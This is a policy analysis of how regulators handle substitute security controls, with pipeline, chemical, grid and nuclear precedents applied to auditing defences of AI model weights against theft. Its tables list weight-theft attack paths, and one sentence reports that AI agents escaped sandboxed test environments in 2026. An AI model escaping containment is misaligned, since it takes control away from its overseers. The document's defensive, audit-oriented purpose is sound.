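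The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which is responsible for pipeline security, relied on voluntary guidelines and reviews until the attack. It then issued two compulsory directives. The Department of Homeland Security's *Ratification of Security Directives* (2023) describes their history. The first directive, in May 2021, required operators to report attacks, appoint a cybersecurity coordinator and look for gaps in their defences. The second, in July, was prescriptive. It required operators to adopt specified measures, write a plan for responding to attacks, and have an outside party review their network design every year.

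An operator could ask TSA to approve another procedure in place of a listed one. TSA's administrator, David Pekoske, told the senators that his staff reviewed such requests "relatively quickly". He also said that an alternative was a different way to reach the same standard.

Six trade associations objected to the directives in August 2021 (AFPM, AOPL, API, APGA, GPA Midstream and INGAA, 2021). They argued that fixed measures couldn't keep up with changing threats, and that rigid rules written without knowledge of each company's systems might make pipelines less safe. They also complained that TSA had published no comparison of costs and benefits and had shared too little information about the threat. TSA had used an emergency power that let it skip public comment, and the associations wanted an ordinary rulemaking instead. A senator said that pipeline owners in her state feared having to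 replace thousands of pieces of equipment.

### 380 requests and 41 answers

In the summer of 2021, TSA had 39 employees working on pipeline security, not counting inspectors, and had recently gained ten cybersecurity specialists. It then received 380 requests for alternative measures, an unprecedented number according to Nextgov's *TSA Implements 'Surge Team' to Allow Pipeline Industry Flexibility on Security Directives*, and had processed 41 of them by July 2022.

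The directives covered about 100 operators, so each sent nearly four requests on average. At 41 requests a year, TSA would have needed more than eight years to get through the other 339, but the directive was due to expire after one year. TSA set up a "surge team" of cybersecurity experts, policy writers and lawyers to speed up the process. The figures don't include how many of the 41 requests TSA approved.

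So many requests could mean that the list suited pipelines badly, or that operators wanted to avoid expensive measures. In December 2021, after operators complained, TSA revised the list's time limits for installing software updates on office systems. An amendment like this can deal with dozens of similar requests at once, so a regulator that keeps receiving the same request should probably change the listed control.

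The warnings about safety have less support. TSA received fewer than ten notifications from operators worried about a future disruption, and the federal pipeline safety agency found no risk of disruption in any of them. This evidence isn't conclusive, because an operator that had already asked for an alternative may have seen no need to send a separate warning. It also has no bearing on the associations' complaints about costs and secrecy.

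### The switch to plans

In July 2022 TSA replaced the list of measures with four outcomes, which TSA (2022) called "performance-based". Operators must:

- separate their office network from the systems that run the pipeline, so that each can keep working safely if attackers get into the other;
- prevent unauthorised access to critical systems;
- monitor those systems continuously for attacks;
- install security updates in good time, according to risk.

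Each operator chooses its own measures and describes them in a Cybersecurity Implementation Plan. TSA must approve the plan, and the operator must then follow it. An approved substitute is therefore as binding as a listed control would have been, and an inspector has a specific text to check. The American state laws on AI also require a developer to follow its own document, but nobody has to approve that document first.

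The switch gave TSA more measures to review. Under the list, an operator needed no permission to use a listed measure, so TSA judged only the exceptions. Now TSA reviews plans that cover everything the operator does. Suppose each of 100 operators uses 40 measures and wants to replace four. TSA would have made 400 decisions under the list, but would have 4,000 measures to review under the plans. This isn't ten times the work, because reviewers can get through familiar measures quickly, but they still have to read about them. In the cost model of rules and standards, TSA had moved nearly all its decisions into the category that takes more work.

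An advantage of reading a whole plan is that it should show whether the operator is relying on the same guard or firewall to make up for several missing controls. A reviewer who sees only a single request to drop multi-factor authentication can't easily tell what else protects the system.

The plans also contain their own substitution clauses. TSA's *Renewal with revision to the Security Directive (SD) Pipeline-2021-02 series* (2024) requires multi-factor authentication or other controls that reduce risk by a "commensurate" amount. If an operator doesn't use multi-factor authentication on certain control-room workstations, where staff may need to act in seconds, the plan must specify what manages access instead. If an update would severely disrupt a pipeline's operations, the plan must describe other protections and give a timeline for them. A plan can therefore involve the same judgements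 as the 380 requests did.

An operator that later wants to change an approved measure for 45 days or more must ask TSA to amend the plan. It may file the request up to 50 days after the change takes effect, so a new substitute can be in use before TSA knows about it. TSA may approve the change if it is in the public interest and provides the required level of security. The directive sets no deadline for TSA to respond, but an operator has 30 days to ask TSA to reconsider a denial.

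### How long the plans took

TSA doesn't appear to have published its average approval time for plans. In a statement prepared for the White House budget office, TSA (2026) reports that operators' first submissions between 2021 and 2023 often needed several rounds of revision. Operators were confused about what TSA wanted and how much detail to give, and TSA resolved this in individual meetings. The account comes from a study of only three companies, but Thaw's security officers had made a similar complaint.

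By July 2024 every operator that TSA had identified as critical had an approved plan, so the slowest approvals took at most about two years from the change of approach. That is much faster than the eight years implied by the old queue, but the comparison slightly overstates the plans' advantage, because TSA had more staff by then and had already spent a year learning about the operators' systems.

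TSA's estimates of its own work are more precise.

| Yearly task, for each of 100 operators | TSA hours per operator | Total TSA hours |
|---|---|---|
| Review the updated implementation plan | 32 | 3,200 |
| Inspect the operator | 48 | 4,800 |
| Review the plan for testing the defences | 4 | 400 |
| All three | 84 | 8,400 |

If one person works about 1,800 hours a year, this is the work of fewer than five people. An operator spends about 800 hours a year on its own paperwork, half of it on updating the implementation plan. These figures cover keeping approved plans current, and the first round must have taken far longer.

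The four hours for reviewing the testing plan look short. Under the directive, an operator must test at least a third of its measures each year and all of them within three years, and send TSA the results. In four hours, a reviewer can confirm that the schedule covers every measure, but would struggle to judge whether the proposed tests would expose a weak substitute.

### The directives in 2026

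The outcomes have become more detailed over time. Davis Wright Tremaine's *TSA Updates Cybersecurity Requirements for "Critical" Pipelines and LNG Facilities* (2023) notes that the 2023 version kept the flexible approach but added requirements on testing, reporting and documentation. The 2024 version clarified several deadlines and definitions. Schuett and colleagues expected AI regulation to move from principles towards rules as well.

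TSA's directives are still temporary. The agency announced in July 2022 that it would start work on a permanent rule, and it published a proposal in November 2024. The latest directives took effect in May 2025, and in January 2026 TSA was still collecting plans under them and budgeting for three more years of doing so. Operators have been investing in long-lived equipment under rules that TSA has to keep renewing. That uncertainty could matter as much as the content of the rule to an AI developer deciding how to build a data centre.

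### Chemical plants and the ban on requiring a measure

The Department of Homeland Security had faced the same problem on a larger scale with chemical plants. A 2006 law required it to protect plants holding chemicals that terrorists might steal or release. The department wrote 18 "risk-based performance standards" for tasks such as securing the perimeter, preventing theft and protecting computer systems. Each high-risk plant had to submit a security plan that met these standards.

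The law also barred the department from rejecting a plan because it included or lacked any particular measure. A reviewer could tell a plant that its perimeter wouldn't delay an intruder long enough, but couldn't tell it to build a fence. If the plant then proposed cameras and more patrols, the reviewer had to judge whether those would cause enough delay. Reviewers had no list of required measures to check a plan against, so they had to assess every measure as they would a substitute.

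In April 2013 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, estimated that the department would need another seven to nine years to review the roughly 3,120 plans in its queue. The department expected to review 30 to 40 plans a month, which would take about the same time.

The backlog was gone much sooner than GAO first estimated. In 2015, GAO estimated that the remaining 900 or so plants would take nine to twelve months, and the department reported at the end of 2016 that it had finished. Officials credited a more efficient review process, updated guidance and a new system for managing cases. The standards didn't have to change, so GAO's first estimate is better evidence of a badly run review process than of a flaw in outcome-based rules. But some plants had waited years to learn whether their security was acceptable, and a thief could have exploited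 the delay.

In December 2014 Congress also passed a law that let lower-risk plants get quicker approval if they certified that they had adopted specific measures listed by the department. By 2017 only two of 2,496 eligible plants had done so. Officials thought that most plants had already submitted ordinary plans, that some found the measures too strict, and that some valued the inspection they would otherwise receive.

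The timing probably explains much of this, because a plant that has already written a plan gains little from a shortcut. For a weight-security standard, the regulator could avoid the problem by publishing the list first and making it the normal route. Developers would then do extra work only if they departed from the list, and the regulator could spend its time on those departures.

The programme's legal authority expired in July 2023 because Congress didn't renew it, so the department could no longer make plants follow the plans it had spent years reviewing. A list of controls in the law would also have stopped being binding, but companies and insurers could still have used it as a public benchmark. Confidential plans written for individual plants are much less useful to anyone else.

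### Exceptions for equipment that can't comply

Power companies had a narrower right to depart from listed controls. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit, writes security standards for the grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. About 1,670 American organisations must follow these standards.

The first version of the standards, which FERC approved in 2008, required some controls only where "technically feasible". Much of the grid's equipment lasts for decades, and strict rules would have forced companies to scrap machines that still worked. FERC accepted this reason but didn't want companies to decide for themselves that they were exempt. NERC therefore created the technical feasibility exception, which required a company to apply to one of the regional bodies that enforce the standards. According to FERC's *Virtualization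 Reliability Standards* (2025), the application had to include a justification, an alternative, and a plan to eventually stop needing the exception.

The company also had to fit one of six listed circumstances, and its alternative had to achieve "at least a comparable level of security". For example, if the panel that controls a door lock can't enforce the required password rules, its owner might lock the panel in a cabinet and cut it off from other networks. The process resembles the payment-card rule on compensating controls, except that the payment-card worksheet doesn't include a plan for removing the obstacle.

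NERC reported to FERC on the use of exceptions every year, beginning with its *Annual Report on Wide-Area Analysis of Technical Feasibility Exceptions* (2011). By 2024 it was reporting a significant fall in new applications. But its 2025 report found that the number of companies with exceptions was stable, according to FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026). A company can rely on an old exception for years without applying for a new one, so the fall in applications doesn't show that the equipment had caught up with the rules.

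In 2025, FERC asked why anyone still needed exceptions for old equipment after more than 15 years. The Edison Electric Institute, a trade group for power companies, replied that the standards also can't be met by some new equipment, such as protective relays, which cut the power when they detect a fault. The plans for ending exceptions were evidently not enough while companies kept buying equipment with the same limits. AI developers could do the same with chips. A regulator that excuses a developer because its current chips lack a security feature should also require the developer to ask for that feature in its next order.

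### Why FERC gave up approval in advance

In 2024 NERC asked FERC to replace "technically feasible" with "per system capability" in nine requirements and to add the new phrase to six others. A company that could show a system could not perform a required action would choose its own alternative without prior approval and keep the paperwork for its next audit.

NERC wanted to reduce the administrative burden, and the companies gave examples of it. When a company installs another door panel of a type that already has an exception, it has to apply again, even if the reason and the alternative are identical. MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, said the process was long and had many steps. FERC agreed that waiting for approval could delay security improvements.

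FERC still objected that audits would be its only way to learn how many exceptions companies were using, and that the duty to adopt an alternative appeared in NERC's explanations but not in the standards. In 2008 it had rejected similar wording that would have let companies accept a risk instead of meeting a requirement, because they "should not be able to opt out" of a mandatory standard.

In March 2026 FERC approved the new wording, with three conditions:

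1. NERC must write clear criteria for when a company may use the exception, what it must document, and its duty to adopt an alternative.
2. Companies must report each exception, including the requirement concerned, the reason and the alternative.
3. NERC must send FERC a yearly report with anonymised totals and an account of the alternatives in use.

A substitute now needs an explanation but no prior approval, as under the EU Code. This works well for door panels, because companies have dealt with them for years and the alternatives are familiar, so a reviewer gains little from approving another one. It works less well for a new kind of substitute, because the regulator may read about it only after it has failed.

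FERC's decision also relies on a prediction about how many exceptions companies will need. NERC expected no great rise under the easier process, while the Edison Electric Institute expected companies to need more as the standards became more demanding. Evidence will take time to arrive. Companies may adopt the new standards early, from November 2026, and NERC's criteria have to be ready by then. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) gives 1 April 2028 as the date for everyone else. FERC's formula seems to give 1 July 2028, since it sets the date as the start of the first quarter that begins at least 24 months after 26 May 2026. NERC's first yearly report is due 12 months after the standards take effect for everyone.

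### The workload for a regulator of AI developers

If ten AI developers each propose five substitutes a year, as in the earlier example, their regulator receives 50 proposals a year. The table shows how the regulator's workload depends on what it does with each one. The 32 hours are TSA's estimate for reviewing an updated plan, and the other hours are hypothetical.

| What the regulator does | Hours each | Number a year | Total hours | Full-time staff |
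|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews each developer's plan at TSA's pace | 32 | 10 | 320 | 0.2 |
| Studies the case for each substitute for two weeks | 80 | 50 | 4,000 | 2.2 |
| Has two specialists test each substitute for four weeks | 320 | 50 | 16,000 | 8.9 |

Even the most thorough option needs only about nine people, and a government could easily pay them. Finding them would be harder, because few people have the right expertise and the developers would offer them much higher salaries. If the regulator could recruit only three, testing all 50 substitutes would take about three years, and by then the regulator would have received another hundred.

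The proposals would also arrive in bursts, because developers often release models within weeks of each other and would all have to respond to a new standard at about the same time. TSA got its 380 requests because it gave a whole industry a new list with short deadlines. An AI regulator could reduce the number of initial proposals by circulating a draft list, asking developers which controls they couldn't use, and correcting the obvious mistakes before the list took effect.

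A backlog of applications does most damage if the rules don't specify what a developer should do while it waits. Letting the developer use its substitute during the delay puts the weights at risk, while requiring the listed control costs the developer money and may hold up a better design. Since nobody can recall stolen weights, requiring the listed control seems safer as a general policy. Emergencies, such as the discovery of a serious flaw in that control, should be an exception. A deadline for the regulator would also help, provided that missing it didn't count as approval.

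The regulator could require advance approval only for the substitutes that matter most. A developer would need approval before replacing the limit on how fast weights can leave a data centre, because a failure could expose the whole model. Swapping one good brand of door lock for another could require only a report. The power companies' experience suggests that one approval should cover identical equipment, so that a developer doesn't have to apply again for every new rack of servers.

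MISO proposed a central record of common exceptions and accepted alternatives, which would save companies from repeating each other's applications. FERC left that decision to NERC. A similar record for AI would help a regulator treat developers consistently, which HHS failed to do in the M.D. Anderson case. But it would be difficult to publish. Anonymised totals reveal little about any one of 1,670 power companies. With ten AI developers, though, if only one could plausibly need a listed substitute, a thief might infer whose defences to study.

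## Proving and auditing a substitute control for model weights

A regulator needs a method for deciding whether a substitute works, however many staff it has. A developer might, for example, want to replace confidential computing, which seals off a running model's weights inside the hardware, with a cap on outbound network traffic. The cap is a serious defence, and anyone can calculate its effect, but it doesn't do the same job as confidential computing.

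### A traffic cap in place of confidential computing

The developer runs a one-terabyte model on older chips that don't support confidential computing. Replacing them would be expensive and take a year. The developer proposes a device at the edge of its network that limits how fast data can leave, and argues that the model would be out of date before a thief could finish copying it.

One terabyte is eight trillion bits, and dividing that by the cap gives the copying time. The cap also limits how many customers the developer can serve. The table assumes four bytes per token and 50 tokens per second for each user, as in the earlier bandwidth example.

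| Cap on outbound traffic | Time to copy the model | Simultaneous users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 625,000 |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 625 |
| 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years | About 60 |

The developer's argument is fairly good if the cap is 100 kilobits per second, because a thief would need two and a half years to copy the model, and few models are still worth stealing after that long. But that cap would let only about 60 people use the model at once. A popular service would need a cap closer to one gigabit per second, and a thief could then copy the model in an afternoon.

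Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* describes a cap on outbound traffic that the company had introduced by May 2025, when it launched Claude Opus 4. Anthropic called its limits "preliminary" and used them partly to detect unusual traffic so that its systems could block the transfer. It expected eventually to set the limits low enough that a thief would struggle to finish copying the weights before being detected. The cap was one of more than 100 controls, including two-person approval for access to weights, so this example doesn't support relying on a cap alone.

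The alarm matters because a cap only slows a theft. If the security team takes three days to notice a theft and stop it, the thief gets about 3% of the model under a cap of one megabit per second, and all of it under a cap of one gigabit per second.

The bigger problem is that the cap does not meet the objective that the EU Code pairs with confidential computing, which is preventing unauthorised access to weights during use. The cap has no effect until after that access has happened. An administrator who can read the machine's memory could alter the model, or run a private copy on a spare machine in the same building. The copy's answers would be small enough to send out under any of these caps.

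The administrator could also copy the weights to a portable drive, which takes about 33 minutes at 500 megabytes per second, and walk out with it. The cap has no effect on this route.

| Attack path | With confidential computing | With the cap alone |
|---|---|---|
| An administrator reads the running model's memory | Blocked | Open |
| An intruder who controls the operating system does the same | Blocked | Open |
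| Someone installs altered software to obtain the key | Blocked, because the hardware must first prove what it is running | Open |
| A thief sends a readable copy over the network | No readable copy to send | Slower |
| A thief carries out a readable copy on a disk | No readable copy to take | Open |
| A thief attacks the chip physically | Often open | Open |

("Blocked" assumes that the hardware has no serious flaw.)

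An auditor should therefore reject the cap as a substitute. A second reason to reject it is that the Code already lists a limit on outbound data under a different objective. The developer should have had a cap anyway and would be counting it twice.

The developer might reply that confidential computing isn't "appropriate" for its older chips. That claim needs different evidence from the claim that the substitute is adequate, and the auditor should make the developer choose one. Otherwise the developer can defend a weak substitute by arguing that it hardly needed one.

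### The steps of an audit

The case suggests six steps:

1. Fix the objective and the attacker.
2. List the attack paths that the original control closed.
3. Check each path under the substitute.
4. Inspect the configuration.
5. Test the substitute.
6. Set what would reopen the approval.

The auditor should finish the first step before reading the developer's argument. The developer began with a thief who sends the weights over the network, and the cap works against that thief. If the auditor had accepted "slow down network theft" as the objective, the rest of the audit would have gone smoothly but reached the wrong answer.

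The definition of the assumed attacker also has to come from a source other than the developer's proposal. The auditor can use the Code's minimum of insiders and roughly ten professional attackers. Otherwise, a developer could drop most of the open paths from the table by assuming that everyone with an administrator's account is honest.

In the second step, the auditor lists only the attacks that the original control protected against. A full list of ways to steal from a data centre would take months to compile and would obscure the comparison. The auditor should still include attacks that the original control blocked by accident, since the developer will lose that protection too.

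Suppose the developer returns with a stronger package. It keeps the cap at 100 kilobits per second, removes drives and working ports from the servers, bars administrators from logging in to machines that run the model, and has guards search everyone who leaves. These controls largely prevent people from carrying the weights out on a drive, and they make theft by an administrator much harder. An intruder who finds a flaw in the operating system can still read the weights, and ten professionals with several months might well find one. The package isn't equivalent to confidential computing, but if the rules allow temporary exceptions, an auditor could reasonably accept it for a year, until the new chips arrive.

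The fourth step is to check whether the package exists as described. A cap of one megabit per second can apply to the whole site or to each machine. If 100 machines can each send one megabit per second, a thief who controls all of them can copy the model in 22 hours instead of 93 days. The auditor also has to look for connections that bypass the device, such as a link for remote maintenance or backups.

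The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes a useful technique for this in *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026). When auditors examine how a company develops its models, they obtain a complete inventory of the models and check it against other records, such as training job logs, before choosing a sample. An auditor of the traffic cap could compare the developer's list of outbound connections with its bills from network suppliers, because a sample drawn only from the developer's list would never include the forgotten maintenance link.

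The approval should end when the facts behind it change. A smaller model, for example, needs a tighter bandwidth cap, because at 100 kilobits per second a thief can copy a 100-gigabyte model in 93 days. The auditor should also review the approval if the developer adds a network link, raises the cap, or learns of a flaw in one of the other controls. Developers can also drop those controls. In 2025 Anthropic said it might remove or adjust its stronger protections if it concluded that Claude Opus 4 didn't need them. If a substitute works only alongside door searches, ending the searches should reopen the approval, even if the substitute itself hasn't changed.

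An expiry date is a useful backstop, because the developer may not notice that any of this has happened.

### Documents, configuration checks and attacks

An auditor can read documents, inspect the real system or pay someone to attack it. These methods answer different questions.

| Method | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Document review | Whether the substitute would achieve the objective if it worked as described | Whether anyone has installed it |
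| Configuration check | Whether the control is present and set correctly on the day | A path that nobody thought to check, or a setting that someone changes later |
| Adversary test | That a particular attack succeeds | Attacks the testers didn't try or weren't able to carry out |

Document review was enough to reject the original traffic cap, although the method has a poor reputation because good documents are easy to write. The auditor needed only the objective, a list of paths and some arithmetic, so a test would have wasted money. It makes sense to start with the cheapest method and move on to others only if the substitute passes.

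A configuration check gives much firmer evidence about specific facts, such as whether the device drops traffic above the limit. The auditor can also automate the check and run it every hour, which is far better than a yearly visit. Configuration checks work less well for a control meant to contain a clever opponent. In 2026, AI agents left test environments that were meant to isolate them, so confirming that a sandbox is installed does not prove that it will contain an agent.

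If testers acting as adversaries extract the weights even once, the defences have failed, regardless of the paperwork. An unsuccessful attempt gives some evidence that the defences work, but usually less than the developer wants.

### What ten failed attacks prove

Suppose each attempt has the same chance of success, *p*, and no attempt affects another. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives an upper limit for the success rate at 95% confidence:

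*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If ten attack attempts all fail, the 95% upper confidence limit on the attackers' success rate is 26%, because a system that attackers could break at that rate would still have a 5% chance of surviving all ten.

| Attempts, all failed | Upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | Just under 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Showing with 95% confidence that an attack succeeds less than 5% of the time takes 59 failed test attacks in a row. RAND's SL3 attackers can spend up to $1 million on an operation, so 59 tests that fully imitate them could cost $59 million. Even a 5% success rate leaves a large risk if a thief can keep trying, since 20 independent attempts would have a 64% chance of at least one success.

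If the testers do succeed, the developer will repair the flaw, which changes the system. The testers' earlier failed attacks are weaker evidence that the repaired system is secure, particularly if the repair introduced another flaw.

Real attempts aren't independent either, and this usually makes the evidence weaker. If 26% of testing teams know a trick that always works against a certain system and the other teams always fail, a team chosen at random has a 74% chance of failing all ten of its attempts, compared with 5% for independent attempts. Its ten failures provide no more evidence than one, so the upper limit stays at 95%.

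The example is extreme, but most testing has some of this problem. A team uses the same tools and habits each time. Defenders are more alert after the first attempt, so later attempts may fail as much because of that alertness as because of the control. Testers also work within rules, so they can't threaten an engineer's family or wait two years for a good moment, whereas a state might do both.

An auditor can learn more from a small number of tests by choosing where the testers start. Testers who spend six weeks failing to get past the login page learn nothing about a substitute for confidential computing. It would be better to give them the design documents and an administrator's account on a machine running the model, and ask them to read the weights. Using several teams with different backgrounds would also help. Each team should report how far it got and what stopped it, because a failed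 attack is evidence for the substitute only if the substitute is what stopped it.

### Mock attacks on American nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators have the same difficulty, since they can't wait for thefts of plutonium to find out whether the guards are effective. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) begins with a "design basis threat", which describes the characteristics, equipment, methods of attack and tactics of the attackers a site must defeat. Power plants have to defend against sabotage that could release radiation. Two fuel facilities that handle the most sensitive material must also defend against theft.

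The regulator defines the threat a plant must defend against, so the plant can't make its task easier by assuming weaker attackers. The EU Code partly allows AI developers to do this.

The NRC then stages a mock attack, called a force-on-force inspection, at each site every three years. According to the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, inspectors first walk round the site and play out attacks on a model of it. They use what they learn to design scenarios that target possible weak points, with technical support from active-duty members of US Special Operations Command. A mock attacking force carries out the scenarios with simulated weapons and explosives. The site provides a second team of guards for the exercise while its normal guards continue to protect it.

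In 2025 the NRC conducted 18 of these inspections, usually with two exercises each.

| Outcome in 2025 | Exercises |
|---|---|
| Effective | 30 |
| Marginal (the attackers simulated destroying part of a vital set of equipment) | 1 |
| Ineffective | 2 |
| Total completed | 33 |

Bad weather cancelled two more exercises, and a gap in government funding cancelled another. Eight exercises between 2018 and 2025 were ineffective, with no more than two in any year. All eight led to a "green" finding, the NRC's lowest grade of significance. That grade seems odd for an exercise the defenders lost, but outsiders can't judge whether it was right because the NRC keeps the details secret.

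The NRC describes the purpose of the exercises as finding significant deficiencies in a site's defences. When an exercise finds one, the site has to put temporary measures in place where appropriate while it works on a permanent repair. The exercises would be poor evidence for certifying a plant, because two effective exercises are like two failed attacks, which only put the upper limit on the attackers' success rate at 78%. An AI regulator would do well to use adversary tests the same way the NRC does, to search for faults in a substitute that has already passed on other grounds.

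The precedent also mostly concerns physical security, while a thief may be able to steal weights without entering the building. The NRC inspects computer security separately. In 2025, those 26 inspections produced 41 of the 61 security findings at power plants, while force-on-force inspections produced five. The NRC expects the number of computer security findings to fall as the plants' programmes mature.

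The NRC is about to involve plants more in planning and running the exercises that test them, and after the 2026–2028 cycle it plans to observe a single exercise run by the plant. This will save money, and a plant may be more willing to look for its own faults if outsiders aren't grading it. But a plant that designs the attack can avoid the weakness it is most worried about. A regulator of AI developers has less need to accept that risk because it would have so few developers to test.

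### Britain's outcome-based principles

Britain kept using fixed security measures for longer than its legislation required. In *UK Experiences of Implementing Outcome Focused Security Regulation*, Sims (2020), an official at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), writes that the 2003 regulations weren't inherently prescriptive, but that the regulator and the sites applied them prescriptively because they lacked the skills and staff for anything else.

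The regulator first attempted change in 2012 with a new document, in which it asked sites to meet objectives and justify their arrangements. But the document kept directive language and specific security solutions, and the regulator had involved the industry too little in writing it. Sims reports that it didn't fully change the culture. Drafters of substitution clauses face a similar risk, because firms may treat the listed controls as the only safe option even when the clause allows others.

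In 2017 ONR published new principles without any model standards. *Security Assessment Principles for the Civil Nuclear Industry* (2022), the current edition, still lets a site depart from the principles themselves. The site must "demonstrate equivalence to the outcomes" that the principles would achieve, and inspectors may examine its case in greater depth. If the approach is very different, ONR suggests discussing the method of proof beforehand. For the traffic cap, discussing the objective beforehand could have saved the developer months of work.

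The principles don't let sites reinterpret certain requirements, such as the government's rules on vetting staff. That supports excluding some controls from substitution, and vetting would be a good candidate for exclusion at AI developers too.

A nuclear site may argue that an improvement isn't worth making because the facility will soon close. If that is the main argument, ONR tells inspectors to accept it only if the closing date is irrevocably fixed and security is suitable until then. An AI auditor could apply the same test to the developer that is waiting for new hardware to replace its old chips. A signed order and a date for switching off the old machines would justify a temporary exception, but a plan to upgrade "next year" wouldn't.

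It is hard to say how well the British approach has worked. Sims called the change "extremely challenging" and said ONR had needed to improve its staff's skills significantly, though he also saw more ownership of security and a better culture at the sites. ONR (2023) reported that an independent review by Templar Executives had found many areas of good practice. ONR said it would share the detailed findings with the sites, but did not include them in its announcement. Both accounts come from the regulator that designed the system.

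ONR said it could move away from prescriptive rules because the sites had become much better at managing security since 2003. The sites had been regulated for 14 years before the change, and some still struggled afterwards.

### The Sellafield conviction

Under *The Nuclear Industries Security Regulations 2003*, every civil nuclear site must have a security plan approved by the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). ONR can amend the plan before approving it, and the site must then comply with it. Any substitute control in the approved plan is therefore legally binding, much like the measures in an American pipeline operator's plan.

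The British regulations give ONR several other powers that would be useful for model weights. A site must report any failure to follow its plan within 24 hours of learning of it, even if nobody has exploited the failure. ONR can order a site to adopt a particular measure or to prove that its plan is still adequate. It can also state in writing that a certain departure from the plan is unlikely to harm security, and the site is then not in breach. ONR gives its inspectors a template of this notice for changes to security arrangements. An AI regulator could issue such a notice for identical replacement parts.

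ONR first prosecuted a company under the regulations in a case about Sellafield, a huge site in north-west England that stores nuclear waste and plutonium. In October 2024 a court fined the state-owned company that runs it £332,500 for three offences between 2019 and 2023, plus about £53,000 in costs. According to ONR's *Sellafield Ltd fined £332,500 for cyber security shortfalls* (2024), the company had broken its own approved plan by:

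- failing to protect sensitive nuclear information adequately on its computer network;
- failing to arrange a yearly check of its operational technology by an authorised tester;
- failing to arrange the same check of its information technology.

ONR found no evidence that anyone had exploited the weaknesses, but it didn't need any to prove the offences. The second and third offences depended only on whether an authorised tester had done the yearly check. The first required more judgement because the plan had to provide "adequate" protection, but the company pleaded guilty, so the court never had to settle a dispute about what that meant. Other evidence also pointed to poor security, with NucNet reporting that 75% of the company's servers were vulnerable to attack.

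A regulator that approves a substitute control should write some of the conditions of approval so that an inspector can check whether they have been met. Experts would argue at length about whether a developer had complied with "The developer shall limit outbound traffic appropriately." They would have much less to argue about if the condition were "Total outbound traffic from the site shall not exceed 100 kilobits per second, and an authorised tester shall verify this every year."

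Sellafield also shows that an approved plan achieves little by itself. According to Computer Weekly, its lawyers said that the company had security systems, but that they "were not sufficiently adhered to for a period". Martin reports in *Sellafield, UK’s largest nuclear site, fined £330,000 for cybersecurity failings* that Sellafield had told ONR it was doing the yearly checks when it wasn't. As a simple precaution, the tester could send each report straight to the regulator. If no report arrived, the regulator would know within weeks that something was wrong.

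The remedy was slow. ONR put Sellafield under its highest level of attention for computer security in 2021/22, two or three years before the fine. The company later brought in new leaders and more resources, and ONR (2025) moved it down one level in November 2025, still short of routine attention. Four years of poor security is bad at a nuclear site, where ONR thinks recovery from a ransomware attack could have taken 18 months. At an AI developer, four years could cover the whole useful life of several models.

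### Who could audit a leading developer

An auditor of the traffic cap needs to know how AI chips handle memory, how data centre networks work, and how a professional thief would attack both. Few people know all three, so the work needs a team. The NRC borrows commando expertise from the military rather than expecting its inspectors to have it. An AI regulator could likewise employ a small permanent staff and bring in intelligence officers or chip engineers when a case requires them.

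Some of the team would need security clearance. A realistic description of a state attacker may draw on classified information, and an auditor who can't read it will have to guess what the attacker can do. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, similarly publishes its security principles but gives the annexes that define the required outcomes only to people who need them and can protect them. Requiring clearance would shrink an already small pool of candidates, because many AI specialists work outside their own country and might not qualify. A cleared official could write the attack scenarios and give uncleared testers only the instructions they need.

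The auditor's financial conflict of interest is easier to fix. An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, as happens in payment-card security. Britain charges nuclear companies fees for regulating their security. An AI regulator could likewise charge each developer a fee and choose the auditor itself. Developers could instead hire from a list of authorised testers, as Sellafield's plan required, but they could still pick the most lenient one.

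The findings also need protection, because a report that lists every attack path and test result would help a thief. The NRC publishes the number of exercises and failures but keeps the details in a separate, unreleased report. It also withholds details of its more serious findings at each plant. An AI regulator could publish whether each substitute passed, which class of attacker it was judged against and when the approval expires. It might have to delay announcing a failure until the developer had fixed the fault.

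Illinois lets a developer require its auditor to read sensitive material on the premises, which protects the material but makes the auditor's work harder for anyone else to check. The regulator should at least be able to read the full report there.

Giving auditors access to the weights can also increase the risk of theft. If 50 employees could copy the model and five auditors received the same access, 10% more people could steal it, and the developer would know the auditors less well than its employees. Most audit work doesn't require that access, because an auditor can examine settings, logs and floor plans without opening the weights file.

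Testers don't need the real weights, so nothing valuable is lost if they succeed in stealing their target. The developer can fill a one-terabyte file with random numbers, store it under the same protections as the real weights and ask the testers to steal it. To test attacks on a running model, the developer can load a publicly downloadable model onto an identical machine. The test machine must have the same settings as the original, which the auditor can confirm with a configuration check.

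A firm that audits several developers poses a more serious risk, because a thief who obtained its files could see which developer's weights were easiest to steal. Using one firm for everyone makes the verdicts more consistent but puts all of those files in one place. The auditor should therefore store the files at least as securely as developers must store their weights, and another party should audit that storage.
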